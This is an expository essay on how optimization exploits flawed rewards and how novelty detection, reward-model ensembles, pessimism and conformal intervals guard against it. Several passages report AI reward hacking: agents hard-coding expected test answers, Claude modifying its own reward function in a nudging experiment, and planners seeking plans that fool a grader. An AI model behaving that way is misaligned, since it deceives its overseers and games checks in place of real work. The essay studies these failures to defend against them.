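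The distinction between new abilities and familiar ones becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time, although every step was already common in the original model's output. Similarly, a long, harmful sequence of individually ordinary steps can lead an agent to a state that nobody has tested, and sampling the original model would not reveal it.

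### Whether trained models pursue reward

Even if training selects for a high score, the trained model may not be trying to get one. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward reinforces whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. If people press a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot learns to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it, but it doesn't automatically learn to care about the button. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

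Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods that don't use an explicit model of the world. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

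Paul Christiano objected in the comments that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than one of trying to complete the task. Training should then favor the first policy, unless reward and task completion always coincide. The reply was that a capable agent might deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals.

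The advantage Christiano describes could be real but slow to take effect. Suppose reward and task completion diverge in 1% of training episodes, so that seeking reward earns 0.01 more on average. If we treat the two motives as two outputs in the simple policy gradient model above, reward-seeking takes 100 times as long to grow as it would with an advantage of 1. Starting from one in 1,000, it would take about 50,000 units of time to reach 50%. Real motives aren't separate outputs with fixed probabilities, so this illustrates only that selection is slower when the advantage is small or the motive starts out rare.

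Another objection is that simple training methods can produce models that adapt to changes in reward without further training. Suppose a network is trained to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and its weights are then frozen. If the reward moves to the other lever, a small network with no memory will keep pulling the old one. But a network that sees its past rewards, and went through many such switches in training, will try the old lever a few times and then change to the other.

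When developers later reported frequent reward hacking, some readers took this as evidence against Turner. In a 2025 reply, Turner pointed out that the models were almost always finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, rather than trying to control the reward itself. Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

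That rate is low for a model that answers once. But if tampering got the top score, best-of-1,000 would select it about 22% of the time. Turner also now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model pursuing reward will often do the same thing as one pursuing task completion, so researchers can't easily tell them apart from behavior alone.

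The motive matters less for whether a system reaches rare situations than it does in this debate. A coding agent that copies the expected answers has found a high-scoring option its developers didn't intend, whether or not its goal is reward. Its goal is more important for predicting what it does next, because a model that aims only to finish tasks has no reason to interfere with its reward when it has no task, while a reward optimizer might.

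### Systems built to please a grader

Turner also argues that some of the worst problems come from an avoidable design choice. In many proposals, one part of a system suggests plans and another part grades them. The first part's only aim is a high grade, which gives it a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. If the space of plans is large enough, the grader would have to correctly grade every deceptive plan in it.

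In Turner's example, a mother could raise her son to want to work hard, or to want her to *judge* that he works hard. At first, the boy studies either way. As he gets smarter, the boy who wants her good opinion starts noticing what sways her judgment, including things unrelated to schoolwork. The boy who wants to work hard can also make mistakes, but he isn't looking for ways to mislead anyone.

Critics reply that this moves the problem to an earlier stage, because somebody still has to give the boy the right values. Strong selection for almost the right value can also end badly. If the mother gets his values slightly wrong, the boy may value difficulty for its own sake, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades.

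Turner notes that people usually consider only a few plans, which is very different from searching through all of them. Choosing among three plans amounts to only about 1.6 bits of selection. But generating the plans can also involve selection. If training has shaped the planner to propose only plans from the top millionth by some proxy, that adds about 20 bits before the planner compares any plans.

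A practical objection is that people will search for high-scoring plans because search works, and a developer who gives it up may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Turner thinks the competitive advantage runs the other way, because a system that searches everything wastes effort defending its grader against the deceptive plans it finds. A smart agent that knows about the optimizer's curse would avoid that kind of search in its own interest. This argument seems right about unlimited search but weaker against limited search with a good evaluator, which has already produced better drug candidates and new mathematics.

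Developers can add optimization from outside a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates several answers and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system therefore optimizes for a high score, even if the language model itself does not.

### Search without an adversary

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison between AI and computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. A hacker studies a defense and looks for a way around it, but the laws that govern training aren't "thinking back", as Pope put it in a later exchange. Pope accepts that a security mindset would be appropriate for a misaligned AI that already exists, but sees the real task as building one that doesn't exploit its specifications, and thinks large pretrained models have brought enormous progress on this. Pope cites research in which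 language models with little pretraining learned shortcuts from a limited set of examples, while those with more pretraining learned the intended grammatical rule.

One reply is that training, though neutral, still searches a huge space of possible programs for ones that score well. That search can find a program with the wrong goal even if nothing is opposing the developer. On this view, developers need to be careful before training starts, when they choose the score and the data, because the trained system might work against them.

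The difference between a hacker and training affects what a patch can achieve. After a developer fixes a flaw, a hacker will study the fix and may conceal the next attack. Training will move toward whatever now scores highest, which may be another flaw, or the intended behavior if the fix has made that the easiest way to score well. Nothing in training hides the results, so ordinary tests remain informative until it produces a model that hides its own flaws.

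A similar reply under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* repeats Soares's point that the trouble starts with a search that reaches strange extremes, and treats an adversary as only a likely result. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whose earlier comments prompted the essay, doubted that practical systems would optimize this way. He argued that a system that ruthlessly pursued a simple goal would keep breaking common-sense rules and would be useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. A useful system has to learn those rules, and it may also learn people's aversion to risk. If it is unsure what people want, it has another reason to avoid extreme states, because few goals favor them.

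Shah also wrote the list of ways out in that discussion:

- People might agree not to build the most dangerous systems.
- Very capable systems might not have explicit goals, much as many people don't.
- AI might make people more capable as it improves, so that no system ever becomes far more powerful than its users.
- Developers might solve the problem for systems slightly smarter than people, and then use each generation to design the next.
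- Fixing each problem as it appears might turn out to be enough.

Shah dislikes the last of these because it is unclear what counts as such a fix. The list depends on AI improving gradually, and Shah would be much less optimistic if progress came in a sudden jump. Gradual progress would let developers see serious but not catastrophic failures and learn from them which situations they had failed to imagine. Yudkowsky's side wants methods that would still work if capabilities suddenly grew faster. Shah considers such methods desirable but possibly too slow and expensive.

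### Aiming for "good enough"

A natural way to avoid extremes is to stop at the first option that meets a target, which economists call *satisficing*. This is a form of conditioning on success, so the optimization pressure again depends on how rare success is. Someone who asks for any valid proof of a famous open problem is asking for something extremely rare, even though they aren't asking for the best proof.

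Even if the agent stops at its first success, a harder target can also raise the share of successes that come from cheating, as hard tasks do in training.

How hard an agent optimizes also depends on how it searches. A planner that lists options in order of cost will return the cheapest one that meets the target, so it minimizes cost even though nobody told it to maximize anything. If the cheapest way to reach a sales target is to mislead customers, the planner will choose that even when the target is modest. An agent that maximizes its probability of meeting its target also keeps optimizing, as in Yudkowsky's example of the cauldron that is already full.

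Quantilizers avoid the problem of search order by choosing at random among the high-scoring options. A developer can limit the other kinds of pressure by capping time, spending or the number of attempts. But a firm that sells an AI system often raises the target once the system meets it, since customers pay for harder work. A system can therefore settle for a good-enough result on every task and still face more optimization pressure each year.

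### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

The argument about extreme outcomes also assumes that a system keeps pushing in the same direction. Statisticians divide a system's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a system's error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A system that optimizes the wrong goal well has high bias, while one that loses track of what it is doing has high variance.

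Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. One always fails on the same 20 tasks, and the other has a 20% chance of failing each time it tries any of the 100 tasks. If a developer runs every task five times and takes the majority result, the first agent still fails 20% of the time, but the second fails only about 6%.

Inconsistency also limits how much a system can change the world. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each of which adds $1 to an account or removes $1 from it. The balance changes by $10,000 if every decision goes the same way, but typically by only about $100 if the agent chooses at random. An inconsistent agent can still do serious damage with a single bad action, such as deleting a database, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan that ends in an extreme state.

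However, an inconsistent system is more sensitive to others selecting among its outputs. Best-of-1,000 selection changes nothing if a model always gives the same answer, but if the model occasionally makes a strange mistake that happens to score highest, selection makes that mistake far more common.

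## Detecting unfamiliar inputs before acting

A system that reaches an unfamiliar situation may do no harm if it detects the unfamiliarity in time. To do this, it needs a *novelty score*, which measures how unusual an input or proposed action is. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system raises an alarm and responds, perhaps by declining to act, asking a person, or falling back on a safe default. A route planner could count how many cars used each road in the past month and keep drivers on the interstate when a detour's count is below a set minimum.

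The threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the guard flags 99% of those but also 1% of ordinary inputs. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false, and a person reviewing them may soon approve everything. The right response depends on the setting. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a car on a highway can't simply stop. A guard that checks one route request at a time also won't detect when too many drivers head for the same side street.

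### Four novelty scores

Many systems classify inputs by giving each class a probability, and the simplest novelty score is how low the highest probability is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this measures uncertainty about which class fits, not whether any class fits. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. In their tests of 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The score can also wrongly flag ordinary photographs that show several objects, because the classifier splits its probability between correct labels.

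Another score measures how far an image's features, the numbers a network computes before classifying it, are from those of the training images. A greater distance means a more unusual image. But the network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which doesn't require telling cats from dogs. When they showed it dogs, a random dog scored as more unusual than a random airplane, cat or truck about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using only the most informative features helped in larger models, but those features differed between kinds of unfamiliar images, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

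A more direct idea is to model the inputs themselves and flag any with a low probability density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs of the familiar kind averaged 3.46 bits, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical photograph. Two other kinds of density model made the same mistake. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density.

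An input can have a high density without being typical. If an image's 3,072 values were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the image with the highest density would be all zeros, a uniform gray. But almost every image drawn would lie about 55 units away from it, and the gray one would never appear. This fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that density models are especially likely to assign high densities to unfamiliar data when it is simpler than their training data. A guard that also flagged unusually high densities would catch the house numbers. However, "typical" has several definitions, and Li and colleagues warn that choosing among them can be arbitrary. They also object, more fundamentally, that judging whether an input came from somewhere else requires the ratio of its density there to its density in ordinary data, and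 a model of ordinary data provides only the denominator.

Developers can also train several models for the same task, an arrangement called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This reveals errors that differ from model to model but not errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the models' scores alone can identify a shared error. Suppose every model gives one undeserved point to answers with bulleted lists. The scores would be the same if lists did make answers one point better, so distinguishing the two cases requires a check that doesn't rely on the scores.

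### What search does to a detector

Searching over more options can cancel the benefit of a detector, as it can with a safety filter. Suppose one in every 10,000 options is a failure that outscores all the acceptable options, and a detector catches 99% of these failures. The failures it misses make up one option in a million. If a system discards flagged options and searches over a million, it returns a failure about 63% of the time. Without the detector, it would reach the same failure rate by searching over 10,000 options, a hundredth as many.

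How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the detector. A system that discards flagged options and keeps looking is searching for failures the detector misses. Suppose the system instead checks only the winning option, and stops to ask a person if the detector flags it. With a million options, the winner is almost certainly a failure, but 99% of the time the detector flags it and the system asks for help. If someone restarts the search after each alarm, this protection weakens, and after 69 attempts there is an even chance that a failure has got through.

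These figures are based on the assumption that the failures the detector misses score no higher than the ones it catches. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that look ordinary, the failures most likely to be selected are also the hardest to detect. Adding the novelty score to the training reward causes a similar problem, because training then favors whatever scores well on both.

### Ensembles of reward models

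In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

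Suppose all five models give one answer a 4, while four give another answer a 3 and the fifth mistakenly gives it a 10. The second answer wins on average, by 4.4 to 4. It loses if only the lowest score counts, and also if half the variance is subtracted from the average, which lowers its score to about 0.5. But if all five models mistakenly give the second answer a 10, it wins under all three rules.

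In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in the gold score under the two cautious rules, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. Plain averaging led to a decline when they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

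Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles were therefore more useful when their members had different pretraining. At the largest model size, summaries picked by a single reward model beat those from the original model 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles with shared pretraining raised this rate to 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

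Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the assistant was trained against an ensemble, roughly half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among ensemble members is useful near the cases they were trained on, but that far from those cases all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

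Afrin and Shihab calculate how much such sharing costs. If the errors of *J* judges have equal variance and an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough because they measured errors against another AI judge. Independent mistakes by that judge would make the panel look less diverse than it is, and mistakes it shared with the panel would go unnoticed.

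If the error in an ensemble's average score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*, the highest-scoring of *K* answers is overrated by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. An ensemble that halves *v* therefore lets a developer square the number of answers, for example from a thousand to a million, without raising the bound. That thousandfold increase is much larger than the hundredfold gain from the detector, but it depends on the errors being light-tailed.

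In a test on 120 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, a panel of five judges picked right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges. None of the more complex ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test was unlikely to detect small differences. Search was also much weaker than in the experiment with 12,500 answers, where the cautious rules had an advantage.

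Newer work tries to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes putting several scoring heads on one shared network, or averaging the parameters of several models into one. The results on pretraining suggest that sharing a network also makes shared errors more likely. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that training a model cautiously on fixed data can increase reward hacking once the model starts learning from new answers, and describes policies that quickly find responses that some ensemble members wrongly score highly. This later stage of training maximized the ensemble's average score without penalizing disagreement, so a more cautious rule might have prevented some of the damage. The paper's formal result also assumes that the damage grows more than proportionally with caution.

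### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues take pessimism, the offline reinforcement learning practice of lowering the score of options with little data, and apply it to answers from a language model. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw *N* answers from the model and score each with the reward model, *r̂*.
2. Give each answer the weight (*r̂* − *λ*)/*β*, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cutoff *λ* so that the weights average 1.
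3. Draw answers again and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or an ordinary answer if none of the *N* draws succeeds.

The weight is the density ratio the algorithm aims for, and the developer controls it through *β*. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. Answers below it never appear, an answer scoring 0.9 becomes 5 times as likely as before, and the top answer becomes 10 times as likely. Drawing more answers makes the estimate of the cutoff more accurate but doesn't change these ratios. A top-scoring failure that makes up one in a million answers therefore becomes one in 100,000, whereas best-of-n would return it almost every time if it drew enough answers.

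If scores range from 0 to *R*, no answer becomes more than 1 + *R*/*β* times as likely. With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty.

The weights come from maximizing the average score minus a penalty proportional to the policy's coverage *C*, the density ratio averaged over its own answers. This targets the right quantity, because a reward model with a typical error of *ε* on ordinary answers has an average error of at most *ε*√*C* on the policy's answers. Leaving out constants, the algorithm falls short of a good comparison policy with coverage *C* by at most

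*ε*√*C* + *βC* + *ε*²/*β*.

With *ε* = 0.001 and *C* = 100, setting *β* to 0.0001 makes each term 0.01, which matches the best that any method can guarantee. Once *N* is large enough, the bound no longer depends on it, so extra computation can't make the guarantee worse. Quality can still decline as *N* grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level. The developer also has to choose *β*, usually without knowing *ε* or *C*.

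With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on the grade-school mathematics tests by about 6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n did. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best *β* for each case but kept *n* fixed. They suspect the differences were small because the questions had right and wrong answers, and best-of-n is nearly optimal for such questions when *n* is well chosen.

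Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this approach holds back all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They propose lowering each answer's score separately. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward as a measure of novelty. The table shows accuracy when the system chose among 512 answers.

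| Test | Reward model only | Novelty score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The combination beat the reward model alone on every test. Choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward also beat the reward model on every test, and it beat the combination on two. The reward model was evidently a poor guide at this level of selection, and ordinary answers were more often right, so these results don't show how the method would perform on tasks where the best answer is unusual. The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues used features from a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on grade-school mathematics with 512 answers to choose from was at most 74.9%, however strongly they weighted the novelty score.

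### Intervals for designs the model chose

A system can also report how uncertain it is instead of raising an alarm. Suppose a model predicts how brightly proteins glow, and 90% of its errors on proteins held out from training are below 0.3. For another protein drawn in the same way, the true brightness has about a 90% chance of being within 0.3 of the prediction. This method, *conformal prediction*, works with any model. But the guarantee no longer holds if the model's predictions influence which protein is chosen, because the choice then favors proteins whose brightness the model overestimates.

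Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out error by the density ratio between the designed proteins and the original ones, so errors on proteins that resemble the designs count more. Designers often know this ratio, or can estimate it, because they control how they produce both sets. A more elaborate version needs no held-out data and accounts for how a slightly different training set would have changed the designs.

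The new protein also gets a weight, and its error could be any size. Suppose the weights of 1,000 held-out proteins add up to about 1,000. If the new protein's density ratio is 100, it has 9% of the total weight, and a 90% interval can still be finite. If its ratio is 200, it has 17%, which is more than the 10% that the interval may leave out, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. With these 1,000 proteins, the interval therefore stays finite up to a density ratio of about 111, and above that its infinite width is in effect a warning that the new protein is too unfamiliar.

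Fannjiang and colleagues tried this on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had already measured. The intervals for designed proteins contained the true value about as often as the method guarantees, but they widened as optimization became stronger. With only 96 training proteins and strong optimization, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the data. A second test, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, used a neural network trained on more than seven million sequences. Even with that much data, over 17% of its designs had an infinite interval at the strongest optimization setting.

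The intervals can also help a designer decide when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness of the designs kept rising as optimization got stronger, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop. But beyond a fairly mild setting, the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of a known protein.

The 90% coverage rate is an average over designs, so intervals for the strangest designs may miss the true value more often. The weights also don't account for the further selection that occurs when someone makes many designs and picks the one with the best-looking interval. Finally, the method assumes that a protein's brightness doesn't depend on how it was chosen. This is a reasonable assumption for proteins, but not for the effects of an inflation rate.

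### Limits of detection

A detector usually learns from ordinary inputs alone, but it has to recognize unfamiliar ones of every kind. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a condition that a detection problem must meet to be learnable, and uses it to prove that detection can't be learned in several settings. For example, if a new disease produces scans identical to some healthy ones, no detector that sees only the scans can tell them apart.

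Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary by problem. Detection is then possible in principle, but developers may not know whether they have enough data for their problem.

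Showing the detector examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if later ones are similar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines. Another method trains a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. If a hospital buys a new scanner, doctors would usually prefer a model that still reads the scans correctly to one that flags them all as unfamiliar.

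Novelty detection also blocks unusual options that are good. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a dangerous failure, another one in 10,000 is a breakthrough, and both look equally strange. If a detector flags 99% of each, finding a breakthrough takes a hundred times as much search, and the options that pass still include one failure for every breakthrough. To improve that ratio, the system needs a test of quality, such as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. In protein design, a system can respond to an alarm by having the protein made and measured, which also supplies some of the missing data, but an agent about to delete a shared database can't safely test that action by trying it.
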